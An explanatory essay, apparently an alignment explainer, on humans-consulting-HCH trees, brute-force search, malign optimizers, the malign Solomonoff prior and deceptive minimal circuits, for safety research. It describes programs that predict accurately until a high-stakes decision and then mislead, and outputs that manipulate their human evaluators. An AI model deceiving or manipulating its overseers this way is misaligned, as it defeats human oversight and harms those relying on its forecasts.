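The case is different if candidates win by manipulating Hugh. The best-scoring text might frighten him into approving it, or lead him through a series of flattering insights until he stops asking questions. The search is then selecting texts for their power over the reader, as Yudkowsky expects his genetic algorithm to do. It optimizes for approval at the Hughs' expense, so it fits the definition of a malign optimizer even if every candidate is only a string of letters. Like the program that misled people about the cipher, it would respond to a new check by finding something that passes it.

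The search is less dangerous than that program in one respect. The program's goal was to get people to use a breakable cipher, but the search has no goal beyond Hugh's approval, so its errors needn't be part of a plan. They could still be disastrous if people act on them, and people would get no warning from the search.

### A bigger evaluator

In the thread where he raised the danger, Christiano replies that the evaluator can be much larger than the search. In the ten-level search, each candidate gets one day of one Hugh's attention. If each of those Hughs has another ten-level tree under him, every candidate gets 30 million years. The whole structure has about 10^20 nodes but is only twenty levels deep, so iterated amplification would need only ten more rounds to imitate it.

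A larger evaluator will catch more overlooked cases, but it helps much less against a text that corrupts everyone who reads it, since every Hugh in an evaluator made of 11 billion Hughs is vulnerable. For this reason Christiano thinks the most interesting question is whether evaluation can be divided up so that each person sees only a little of the candidate. Alignment researchers call this low-bandwidth oversight. The people in the thread have in mind fewer than 100 bits for each Hugh, or about twelve characters, which is so little text that it would be hard to brainwash anyone with it.

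Christiano gives the reasoning behind this in his post *Universality and security amplification*. He describes how a group can answer a question without any member considering anything as complex as the question itself. He plans to argue that any question below some level of complexity is safe for one person, and then that the group remains corrigible (roughly, open to correction) as long as every member does.

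Dividing the checking among many Hughs works well for a formal proof. One Hugh can check that line 40 follows from lines 12 and 31 without knowing what the theorem is, and if every line passes, the proof is sound. Advice about whether to go to war is much harder to divide, because every sentence in it may be true and the fault may lie in what it leaves out. A Hugh who sees twelve characters can't notice an omission, so somebody has to combine the partial judgments, and that person needs a summary that other Hughs wrote.

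Langlois's attack, in which the right input makes the Hughs run an attacker's program, is also more serious here because an exhaustive search tries every input up to a certain length. If a 300-bit candidate can take over the evaluator, a tree of 10^100 nodes will find it even if there is no attacker.

Evaluation may also require further searches. To check a claim that some equation has no solution below a million, a Hugh might have to try all the numbers, and to judge a strategy he might have to look for the opponent's best reply. If these searches were as hard as the original one, the tree would never finish. Christiano expects them to be easier, so that the tree can eventually reach questions that Hugh can answer directly. He gives reasons to hope for this but no proof, and he says security could turn out to be unachievable in other ways.

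A test outside the tree would be very useful. Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) describes an AI agent that works in a sealed room for rewards from a human operator. Christiano objected that it would produce "answers that look good to a human" instead of good answers. Cohen had considered rewarding answers that helped the operator predict facts about the outside world, such as whether a chemical would suppress some biological activity. A persuasive but false answer would then lose its reward when the results came in. Cohen wasn't confident this would work, and for many important questions the results would arrive too late or not at all.

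### Speed, coverage and shared memory

A commenter in the thread with Christiano doubted that brute force was a sensible substitute for insight, even with a secure evaluator, partly because it is absurdly slow. Christiano answered that a network eventually does the tree's work, so the slowness mainly adds rounds of amplification, and the speed of those rounds depends mostly on how fast the network can learn.

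This is a good answer when the network has a pattern to learn. It doesn't help with finding a random 332-bit password, because a network that has learned from shorter passwords still has no better method than trying every possibility. Brute force in the tree can therefore replace human insight only where a network could develop something like insight.

The commenter also pointed out that the evaluators need a way to divide up the possible solutions so that they don't all look in the same place. It isn't always obvious how to do this, for example when a solution consists of numbers that can vary continuously. Christiano's answer was to pick randomly. This adds little work if the number of options is finite. If the tree makes as many random picks as there are options, it will miss about 37% of the options, but one more level lets it make ten times as many picks and miss only about one option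 in 20,000. With continuous quantities, success depends on how small the good region is. If ten settings must each be right to one part in a thousand, a random pick succeeds once in 10^30 tries, and the tree needs at least thirty levels.

The commenter also objected on safety grounds that a more selective search can avoid dangerous regions as it goes, while brute force considers everything and relies entirely on the evaluator for protection. Christiano agreed that brute force only turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of judging solutions securely.

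The last difficulty is that many good searches depend on memory. A person looking for a design remembers what he has tried and learned, and a failure in one direction changes where he looks next. In a plain tree, workers in one branch can't tell those in another what they have found. Some methods need very little memory. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints, keeps everything it needs in one table, which one short-lived worker could easily hand to the next. But the commenter suspected that such methods are simple enough for people to understand anyway, and that difficult scientific problems need a memory too large to pass on. A new worker might spend his whole week reading the notes and have no time left to work on the problem.

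Christiano proposed spreading the memory over many agents, and said it is an open question whether this works. A branch that needs another branch's results can rerun that branch as part of its own work. Suppose ten branches each need to know what all the earlier ones learned. If each branch reruns the earlier ones, and those rerun their own predecessors, the tree carries out 1,023 branch runs instead of ten. This matters little during training, because only a few nodes run at any time and the network supplies the other nodes' answers.

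The commenter's deeper complaint was close to Yudkowsky's. If the tree is just a way of carrying out a search, he argued, the Hughs' good intentions hardly matter, and the result depends on the search method and the evaluator. He thought this left a problem just as hard as the original one. Christiano's hope for a secure evaluator is a partial answer, because the Hughs' judgment would still matter there, but it works only if evaluation can be divided.

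### Would the humans search like this at all?

The agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* plans by considering every possible sequence of actions in an episode, which takes about 2^L evaluations for an episode of length L. Christiano asked Cohen whether this agent would be smarter than a group of 2^L humans, and said he would bet against it. The humans could match the agent by doing the same brute-force search, but "they'd probably do something smarter". Cohen replied that a practical version of the agent would also use something better than exhaustive planning, and that someone would have to check whether each improvement created a new way for optimization daemons to arise.

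A smarter search can also be safer, because it judges fewer candidates. Suppose a lock has 33 switches and only one correct setting. Trying every setting means judging 8.6 billion candidates, and an evaluator that wrongly accepts one in a million will pass about 8,600 wrong ones. If the Hughs discover they can test the switches in three groups of eleven, they have only 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 settings to judge, and the same evaluator has less than a 1% chance of accepting even one wrong setting. This works only if Hugh can test each group separately, but the tree turned to brute force for problems that nobody knew how to divide.

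## How could a program that the tree finds or runs have aims of its own?

Sometimes people need a forecast from data that no Hugh can explain. Suppose a power company has 10,000 daily readings from a sensor in an old turbine, each a 0 (no crack) or a 1 (crack), and wants to predict tomorrow's. The Hughs can still write out every program up to some length, run each for a limited number of steps, discard those that fail to reproduce the record, and take tomorrow's reading from the shortest program left.

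Nothing can manipulate a Hugh into a wrong verdict here, because checking a program against the record only means comparing digits. The surviving program got all 10,000 readings right. But nobody can check its forecast for tomorrow, and the record doesn't show why it was right before. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, warns that a search like this may return a daemon, an agent with goals of its own that predicts well only as long as that serves those goals. For instance, it may predict well because it has worked out that the search discards bad predictors. Under new conditions, a false forecast may serve its goals better.

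Christiano didn't know whether this is a real problem in general, but he was "pretty convinced" that it is one for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. Most of the debate has been about that method.

### A prior over every program

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, resembles the search for a turbine program but has no limit on length or running time. It weights hypotheses by their simplicity and then updates the weights by Bayes's rule as data come in, as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains. The starting weights are the universal prior. Each hypothesis is a program p, and if p is ℓ(p) bits long, its weight is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so every extra bit halves it. The weight of a string x is

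M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means x followed by a 1. (No program in the sum may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.)

The formula doesn't include running time, so a program that needs 10^100 steps for each digit counts as much as one of the same length that needs ten. A very short program can therefore do an enormous amount of computing without counting for less, and Christiano argued in 2016 that agents would end up doing some of that computing.

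*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, starts with a program that simulates a universe with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in six bytes in one language, or about four bytes of real information. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life, and two for a rule that extracts a string of output from the universe, such as "read this cell every so many ticks". He estimates the total at perhaps 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.

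If the program runs for long enough, living things evolve, and those with goals gradually take control of their universe. They discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior must give their universe some weight. They work out which cells such a person would most likely read, and take control of those cells. They also simulate other universes to find people who base important decisions on the prior. Then they set their cells to match whatever those people are about to observe, so their program predicts as well as one that nobody is manipulating, until those people face a decision that the agents want to influence. One such decision is which program to write and run next, since influencing it could let the agents get themselves written into the other universe.

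The agents' program also needs a reasonably large weight, which is harder to argue. An honest program that simulates our universe has to specify the location of the turbine's sensor among all the places in the universe. The agents can ignore nearly all of those places, because they care only about important decisions by people whose version of the prior happens to favour the agents' universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses narrow the field by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which saves the agents 30 to 40 bits.

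Any extra bits needed to describe the agents' universe rather than ours would offset this saving. Describing theirs takes 128 bits if Xu's 16 bytes are right, but nobody knows how many bits ours takes. Xu's figures make it plausible that simulated agents can be specified in few bits, but they don't establish that the agents' program is shorter than the honest one.

### Ten bits

Suppose that two programs reproduce the turbine's record, an honest one of L bits and a malign one that is ten bits longer. The malign program starts with 2^(−10), or 1/1024, of the honest one's weight. As long as both forecast every reading correctly, Bayes's rule leaves the ratio alone. After 10,000 readings the malign program's share of the total weight is

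2^(−(L+10)) / (2^(−L) + 2^(−(L+10))) = 1/1025,

or about 0.1%. Now the honest program forecasts a 0 for tomorrow and the malign one a 1. If the Hughs use the shortest survivor, they never consult the malign program. If they average the two, they put the chance of a crack at 0.1%. Tomorrow's reading is a 0, and the malign program drops out for good. Twenty-seven years of accurate forecasts earned it no extra weight.

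Waiting therefore isn't enough for a malign program to decide the answer. It could do so alongside other malign programs, since 1,024 of them of the same length that all forecast a 1 would together match the honest program's weight. It could also do so if the honest program were slightly less accurate. If the honest program gave each actual reading a probability of 99% and the malign one gave it 100%, the malign program's weight would catch up after 690 readings. Or the honest program might need more steps than the budget allows, so that no Hugh could get an answer from it.

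In the simplest case, the malign program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, so its share is 1024/1025 and it decides the answer. Christiano's 2016 argument is in effect that malign programs are usually in this position when the decision is important. Xu draws the weaker conclusion that simulated agents quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior in such cases.

A small fraction of the weight may be enough if one mistake would be far more expensive than the other. Say that a day's shutdown costs the company $1 million, and a crack in the running turbine would cost $10 billion. A 1/1025 chance of a crack means an expected loss of about $9.8 million, so the company shuts the turbine down. The malign program intended this result and needed only 0.1% of the weight to bring it about. If it forecast a crack only in a running turbine, nobody finds out that the forecast was false,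 because the turbine is off.

### Would the agents manage it?

No program can compute the universal prior, because that would require knowing which programs will never produce any more output. This complicates Christiano's argument in two ways. Nobody can use the prior to make decisions, and the agents can't calculate the prior they are trying to influence.

Anyone who needs an answer in reasonable time will use an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is not fast. The agents in that universe could try to reason about the approximation, but they couldn't simulate it in full if it includes a run of their own universe, because their simulation would have to contain itself and would never finish. They would need shortcuts that are good enough to steer the forecast and take far less computation than the forecast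 itself. People often use such shortcuts. For example, an adviser can guess how a minister will choose between ten experts without simulating the minister. It is an open question whether agents who never get any feedback could do as well.

The prior also depends on the choice of programming language. The usual reply is that versions of the prior in different languages converge with more data, and the usual reply to the prior being uncomputable is that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies are in tension. An HCH tree could only ever use an approximation, so his argument suggests that a long record may not make up for an unlucky choice of language. This would benefit the agents, since most of their 30 to 40 bits come from concentrating on the languages that favour them.

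Cole Wyeth had a different objection, that the prior's reasoning is correct. If it gives weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners might interfere, then we should too, and it's odd to call that an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly retracts this. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Under the prior, the observations could as easily come from the inside of a star, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from a forecaster's sensor. Agents who simulate only decision makers don't need most of those extra bits.

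Wyeth uses a version of the argument by Wei Dai, in which we live in a universe called Predictoria. Another universe, Adversaria, has the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, and a civilization there runs a trillion copies of Predictoria and tampers with crucial events in them. Because the laws are the same, describing them takes the same number of bits whether we are in the original or a copy. If it also takes about as many bits to point to one copy as to the original, the copies together get far more probability than the original.

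Wyeth points out that this requires a lot of Adversaria. Its universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need huge amounts of computing power and must care about universes they will never visit. They may also have to coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they can't compute. Every crucial moment that passes without interference is evidence against them. Wyeth expects Predictoria to learn eventually that nobody is tampering with it, though the worry might influence its decisions for many years. Wei Dai thinks Adversaria could avoid losing weight by scrapping each copy after tampering with it and starting a new one from an untouched copy. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

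Agents in different universes would also want different things, but Xu argues that their influence may not cancel out, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even a hundred equal rivals could avoid getting in each other's way by agreeing that each will interfere with a probability of only 1%.

Some commenters on Wyeth's post would rather fix the forecaster's decisions than the prior, because simulators have no reason to target a forecaster that never gives in to them. Another commenter replied that malign hypotheses don't feel like threats to the agent that holds them, because they are its beliefs about the world, and it can't choose an action without beliefs. Hugh is in a better position because he gets the forecast as a program's output and can decline to use it. But he would need a reason to suspect the program,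 and 10,000 correct readings make it look reliable.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review under Xu's post, thinks the danger applies to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and describes the world from its own point of view, and has little to do with Solomonoff induction itself. In Kosoy's story, wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid, concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and tries to please the simulators. A commenter replied that no argument of this kind could persuade him to stab his family, because human motives stay tied to concrete, nearby things. Kosoy answered that people already do strange things because they expect a god to reward them. If Kosoy is right, a very large tree could reach the being's conclusion through the Hughs' own reasoning, without running any suspicious program.

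The question is still unsettled. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, the most recent of which is Wyeth's.

### What survives in a finite tree

A budget limits a program's running time much more than its length. With ten questions per Hugh, 39 levels are enough to hand out every string of 128 bits, the size of Xu's miniature universe, but the Hughs also have to run these strings as programs. With Hubinger's method for the plain tree, they couldn't run even one machine for a thousand steps. In strong HCH, where the Hughs share a memory and each could carry out one step, a tree of 10^100 Hughs could run each of the 3.4 × 10^38 programs for about 3 × 10^61 steps. Nobody knows whether a civilization would evolve on the grid in that many steps, or whether it would find out about the turbine.

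The same limit applies to honest programs. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that a time limit usually rules out our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it is so inefficient. The remaining hypotheses are shortcuts, such as statistical models and programs that learn from the record. Any agent among them would have to be a compact program with no simulated universe around it. The time limit therefore removes the agents inside simulated universes from Christiano's argument, but a program might still predict well to further its own aims.

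A finite version of Solomonoff induction also keeps its main guarantee. Another commenter describes a version that gives equal weight to every program of up to N bits that finishes within T steps. If some efficient program in this set predicts well and has a complexity of K bits, the method's total error over all the data exceeds that program's by at most K bits. With K = 1,000 and a million readings, the excess averages at most a thousandth of a bit per reading.

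The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In the turbine example, if the malign program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, its one false forecast adds only about ten bits to the average's error before the program is eliminated. A bound of 1,000 bits allows a hundred such forecasts. This hardly matters to someone who makes a million small forecasts, but the bound doesn't protect someone with one important question. The commenter's opponent in the thread made the same objection, that a program with goals can wait any length of time before making a false prediction. He said he would maybe pay $400 for a post explaining why error bounds rule this out.

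The Hughs could also penalise slow programs without excluding them. The speed prior, which Xu discusses, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This penalises programs that simulate civilizations, because the civilizations have to evolve, learn physics and study other universes before they can predict anything. But logarithms grow slowly, so the speed prior protects much less than a strict time limit would. A run of 10^61 steps adds about 203 bits, which brings Xu's 128-bit universe to 331 bits, or 41 bytes.

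The Hughs also don't have to consider every program. If they consider only curves with five adjustable numbers, none will be complex enough to contain an agent, though none may forecast well either. The richer the class of hypotheses, the harder it is to know what it contains. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost anything is then to call one command that runs the quoted text as ordinary Python. Any safety feature added to the new language would be useless, because the shortest programs would bypass it. A class of hypotheses that looks restricted could contain a similar back door that no Hugh has noticed.

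### Does it help to insist on the smallest program?

Christiano thought that the trouble with Solomonoff induction comes from "too much compute", and suspected that the most efficient way to solve a problem never involves a daemon. In *Open question* he asks whether the smallest boolean circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to some level of accuracy could be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates such as AND and OR. It has no loops, so it needs more gates to do more reasoning.

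Intuitively, such a program couldn't have aims of its own. Suppose a circuit uses 5,000 gates to compute a prediction and another 200 to compute whether reporting it honestly would serve the circuit's aims. If those 200 gates have output "yes" in every test, an engineer could replace them with a constant "yes". The circuit would then pass the same tests with only 5,000 gates, and it would always report its prediction honestly.

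This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has an exact definition of a daemon. The 200 gates may also be mixed up with the rest of the circuit, in the worst case by cryptographic scrambling that no efficient procedure can undo. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't give an efficient way to get it from the larger one, which rules out most of the obvious approaches.

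*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that they may be. Consider a large set of problems such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples". A table of ready-made answers grows with every problem, but a learning procedure doesn't. With enough problems, the smallest circuit that solves them all therefore probably trains a model on the examples and then runs it. Suppose that for one of these problems the training produces a deceptive model. Hubinger combines all the problems into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The smallest circuit for this task is the same learning circuit, so when that problem is drawn, it will find and run the deceptive model. Minimizing the size of the circuit doesn't require the model it finds to be minimal too.

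One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would need to learn anything, since good methods for each type of problem could be built in. Hubinger replied that for some tasks, such as finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, it is hard to do better than a general search. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception and would work for any other property. On this reading, Hubinger has shown that two open problems are equivalent but has not solved either. That seems right, because the conclusion depends on the assumption that efficient training sometimes produces deceptive models.

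If the Hughs require fast programs, they may get a fast program that searches for short ones, and the preference for speed doesn't apply to the programs it finds. A strict limit on total steps does cover everything the fast program runs, but the inner search can still pick a program that fits within the limit and has aims of its own.

The mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe also come from selection by past performance, but training adjusts one network of fixed size a little at a time instead of listing every program, so it has no obvious way to find a 16-byte universe. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano told Yudkowsky that "optimization for X is liable to produce a Y-optimizer", which applies to both training and program search. He hoped minimal circuits would be good practice for harder cases, but didn't think they mattered much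 in themselves, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by using the same weights in many parts of a network.

### The people in the room

The Hughs can also put an agent in the tree without searching for anything, by modeling one. Suppose someone asks how a committee of seven will vote. The Hughs might model the meeting in enough detail to compute what each member notices, remembers and decides. The members' reasoning then takes place inside the tree. Each member compares options and picks the one that suits her best, so the tree contains seven optimizers.

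Xu lists several ways a program could predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The typist is in all of these simulations, though only the last also includes outsiders who might tamper with the prediction.

Usually this is harmless. A simulated committee member thinks she is at a meeting and votes as the real one would, which is what the Hughs want to know. She has her own aims, but she isn't choosing her vote for its effect on their answer. That could change if the committee knows that the company relies on such forecasts. If she notices a mistake in the model, she might realise that she is in it and vote differently than she would at the real meeting, in order to influence the company.

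Asking a simulated person for advice is riskier than observing what he does. A tree that is negotiating with a swindler might simulate him to predict his next offer. His lies are useful data if the Hughs only record his behavior. But if they ask him what a fair price would be and pass on his answer, a malign optimizer has written part of the tree's output, and a more accurate simulation of him would lie more convincingly.

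A cruder model avoids the problem by simulating nobody. For example, if the committee chose the cheaper option in eight of its last ten votes, the model gives a forecast of 80%. But it will fail to predict the one vote on which the members have changed their minds, which may be the vote the company is worried about. If the Hughs simulate the members instead, they at least know whom they are simulating, and can be on their guard in a way they couldn't be with the unknown inhabitants of a 16-byte program.

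HCH is itself a simulation of people, but somebody chose Hugh for his character and told him what the job was, while the committee members are simulated only because the question was about them.

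## Could the humans do without open-ended search?

A search through every string or every program is dangerous mainly because the Hughs start it without knowing what it might return. They could refuse to start it. In a company, one impatient employee could defeat such a rule, but everyone in an HCH tree is Hugh. If he resolves beforehand never to run a search or program he can't account for, and he keeps his resolutions, all 11 billion copies start the day committed to the same rule, including any mistakes in it.

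A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* understands Christiano's whole approach in much this way. On this reading, the copies' goodwill means only that none of them is trying to sabotage the work. The tree's safety comes from careful thought in advance about how each copy should act, and a lookup table could in principle take those actions.

To account for a search, Hugh should be able to explain why any candidate that passes his test would be one he wants. He can do this for a proof built from lemmas, because every step is either valid or not. If he searches for the shortest program that matches a turbine's record, he can't give that explanation, because the match doesn't show why the program predicts well. Under the rule, the power company would have to rely on simple curves and past frequencies, and its forecasts might be worse.

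### A problem that takes a year

The rule would cost little if the tree could solve hard problems without such searches. The commenter who compared short-lived workers to transistors doubted this. Set out in full, the argument about uploading a human mind has five steps:

1. However the humans divide it, the problem takes at least a scientist's year of general reasoning.
2. That reasoning has to build on its own results.
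3. Short-lived humans can do it only by acting as a virtual machine, a computer made of people.
4. Nobody knows how to make the thinking on such a machine safe.
5. So the tree either fails at the problem or solves it unsafely.

The commenter had originally asked how anyone could divide up a year of reasoning by someone as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Christiano first objected that this read like a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where another belongs, because people divide the problem rather than the scientist's year. Some Hughs can look at one way of uploading a brain while others look at another. For each method, they can separately list the constraints it must meet and model the steps it involves. A model leads to several hypotheses, and the Hughs can compare each one with many observations. Christiano accepted that some effort would be wasted.

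The commenter agreed with all of this and reworded the first step, but still saw a dilemma. A tree with 30 million years available can easily do a year of work. The difficulty is in combining the results, because someone must understand enough of them to see what to try next.

### A week each or ten minutes each

Christiano asked whether the commenter really thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The 100,000 scientists would have about 1,900 years in total. The commenter would be surprised if they couldn't, but was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, even though that group would have about 19 million years in total. Any number of scientists with two minutes each seemed even less promising to the commenter.

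At 250 words a minute, a scientist can read only 2,500 words of background in ten minutes, compared with 240,000 in two eight-hour days. If a problem requires more background than she has time to read, hiring more scientists doesn't help. The commenter compares short-lived scientists to alchemists, who could pass on a condensed version of what they had learned but were still limited by how long each of them lived. Cutting that time from thirty years to thirty minutes would limit them far more.

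Christiano replied that both the work and the knowledge can be divided. Suppose that, according to a theory, reality is the only thing that satisfies constraints A and B. One person can be responsible for A and another for B, and a third can refer to the theory without knowing either constraint in detail. To find out whether an experiment fits the theory, the third person asks the other two. Nobody has to read all the background, so the calculation about reading speed doesn't settle the question. Christiano asked for an example of something people can do with knowledge in their own heads that a group can't do with the same knowledge spread among its members.

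He could imagine the commenter being right, though, about problems that need unusual creativity or complex concepts that people have to handle intuitively, and about trees in which each human reads fewer than 100 bits. The commenter saw no real difference between such trees and the ten-minute scientists. So the two disagree least about the trees that most restrict what each Hugh reads, and the third step of the dilemma is most plausible in those trees.

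### What formal rules can do

Yudkowsky offered calculus as an example of knowledge that short-lived people couldn't share. Christiano answered that anything people can formalize is easy to distribute, and that intuition only lets them reach the conclusions of formal rules faster.

Differentiating x² sin x shows what he means. One Hugh knows the product rule, which is to differentiate each factor in turn, multiply by the other factor, and add the results. He sends x² to one copy and sin x to another. They look up the derivatives, 2x and cos x, and he writes down 2x sin x + x² cos x. None of them needs to know that a derivative measures a slope, or to spend a week learning it.

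It is harder to decide what to differentiate. A mathematician uses intuition to choose which steps are worth trying, and without it the Hughs may have to try them all. If ten rules could apply at each step and a proof takes thirty steps, there are 10^30 possible sequences. The formal method therefore brings back the brute-force search that the rule was supposed to avoid. However, Hugh can account for this search, because a sequence of valid steps is a proof however he found it. In Christiano's view, the search's slowness doesn't matter much either, because a trained network takes over the tree's work.

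His reply is therefore strong for mathematics and weaker for a problem like uploading. Much of biology consists of judging which measurements to trust and which details to ignore, and nobody has reduced these judgments to rules. Formal work is also risky, as Christiano himself pointed out, because people who only manipulate symbols may not notice that their hypothesis is an optimizer. He hopes that other parts of the tree could examine the hypothesis and find out.

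The fourth step of the dilemma is too broad if formal work can be safe in this way. The commenter treats all sustained reasoning by short-lived people as one opaque machine, but the Hughs can account for some of it. The dilemma still applies to the rest. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists a possible reason for failure: some important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to divide safely.

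### Limiting what each human reads

A rule against dangerous searches works only if Hugh follows it, and a question might include a persuasive argument for making an exception. Christiano's limits on how much each Hugh reads would leave less room for such arguments. In *Universality and security amplification*, he uses "attack" to mean any series of messages that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, and he tries to work out how simple a question must be to be safe.

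He measures simplicity by imagining that he picks a question at random, using any method that isn't actively evil. If µ(Q) is the probability that he picks question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that Hugh would pick once in 100 million tries has a complexity of about 27 bits. The tree should be hard to attack if the Hughs can keep splitting questions until all of them are simpler than the simplest attack on one person. Christiano is sure that this isn't quite the right definition, but it makes the requirement fairly precise.

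Sub-questions aren't automatically simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano imagines generating questions by a method that, half the time, takes a random question and picks one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. If a sub-question Q′ could come only from Q, this guarantees it a probability of just µ(Q)/2N, where µ(Q) is the probability of Q. For N = 16, Q′ could then be as much as five bits more complex than Q. To be sure that Q′ is simpler, it must be able to come from more than 32 questions as likely as Q. "When did it happen?" is a good sub-question because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu.

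Christiano also suggests how to look for attacks. Ten people each writing a question every thirty seconds would produce about two million a year, and he suspects that a little deliberate selection would turn up attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random questions do. He would be surprised if this search found an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions contain no attack, fairly unsafe assuming it for 10^30, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would start. A 100-bit message, which is about twelve characters, can take about 10^30 forms. Most of these are gibberish that nobody would ask, so they aren't equivalent to 10^30 random questions, but even a twelve-character limit isn't obviously strict enough.

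Such limits also keep Hugh from using some of what he knows. Wei Dai's example is translation. Suppose Hugh speaks French and has to translate "Il m'a posé un lapin". He knows the whole sentence means "He stood me up", but if he sees only "lapin", he writes "rabbit", and the copies who handle the other words can't correct him. He learned French from examples and can use what he learned only by reading French, so he has no list of rules to pass on. Christiano accepts that translations will get worse as the pieces get smaller, until the tree can only recommend consulting a dictionary. By then, Hugh has been replaced by an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions.

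A scientist's training may be like this too, if she can use it only with a whole hypothesis in mind. Christiano thinks the loss may be acceptable, because the tree doesn't need to contain every skill. It could work out how to learn French from books, or ask a translator and decide how far to trust him. This depends on whether enough impoverished Hughs could still reason their way to such a plan. If they couldn't, a bigger tree of them would get stuck too.

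In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says it is hard to judge whether Hugh could manage with strictly limited input. Any strict limit removes knowledge that Hugh can reach only by reading a lot at once, so the impoverished version always falls short from Hugh's own point of view. People would instead have to judge it from an impoverished point of view and then ask whether that point of view is good enough, which risks assuming the answer. Christiano thinks this is probably all right, but subtle. He adds that a team may still behave badly on some exotic inputs even if each member is sheltered from them.

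### Would a Hugh recognise a forbidden search?

The tree can carry out a search that no Hugh ordered. Eric Langlois, in his comment on *Prize for probable problems*, notes that this could easily happen if one Hugh asks what the outcome of an action would be, another asks how good that outcome is, and they repeat this for other actions. It could also happen if each Hugh who receives a draft plan asks ten copies for improvements, as a sensible adviser might, and each copy does the same. After ten levels, the tree has compared ten billion plans, although each Hugh has compared only ten.

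A Hugh must compare some things, or he couldn't choose between two proofs, but he could follow the rule by limiting the number of candidates. The root Hugh might allow 10,000 in total and give each of his ten copies an allowance of 1,000, which they divide among their own copies. This stops the runaway improvement of plans, and no Hugh needs to see the whole search. It doesn't stop a dangerous search that needs fewer candidates, or one that the Hughs don't recognise as comparing candidates.

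Christiano gives a harder case in *Universality and security amplification*. One Hugh asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. He then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Together, these innocent-sounding questions set up an optimizer that pursues a written description of someone's values, including any mistakes in it. This doesn't require searching a huge number of candidates, and every Hugh involved is trying to help. Christiano concludes that Hugh must not only be sensible but also know which kinds of optimization cause trouble and avoid them. A sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but Christiano expects it to go well only because he expects the theory to improve.

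Langlois is more pessimistic. He doubts that anyone can write down the rules Hugh would need, or thinks that doing so would be at least as hard as writing them for an ordinary computer. In that case, dividing the work among people gains nothing. Christiano hasn't produced the rules, so this objection stands for now, though it is a prediction about future research, not a proof.

Even with perfect rules, Hugh would need to know what his work is for. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's approach, gives the example of an assistant driving someone to an important meeting who could save time by running over a pigeon. Killing it matters much more if it is the last male of its species than if it is one of thousands in a city with too many pigeons. The assistant can't judge without the context, but if every assistant needs the full context, there is little point in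 dividing the work. Hugh would also need context to judge a search. A request to write ten versions of a sentence and pick the best could come from someone polishing a speech, or it could be one round of selection for a text that no reader can resist.

The Hughs could attach the context to each question. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver suggested passing down the whole chain of questions so that Hugh could notice when he is going in circles. In a ten-level tree with fifty words per question, the chain would be about 500 words long at the bottom, which a Hugh with a day can easily read. But that chain is about 3,000 characters long, and the strictest input limit is twelve characters. At a hundred levels, the chain has 5,000 words, twice as many as a scientist with ten minutes can read.

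Christiano's measure of complexity worsens the conflict, because it guarantees that sub-questions get simpler only if each could have come from many different parent questions. In the example with 16 sub-questions, a Hugh has less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing which question his own came from. This ambiguity protects him from a corrupting message, but it also prevents him from seeing that he is part of a forbidden search.

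Someone could instead check Hugh's behaviour before the tree runs. If he can answer only a billion questions, a thousand people reading one answer a minute could read them all in about eight years of full-time work. They would probably catch an answer that was dangerous by itself. But answers that are harmless one at a time, like a computer's instructions, could still be dangerous together, so the readers would also have to work out what a billion answers could do in combination.

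### The price of caution

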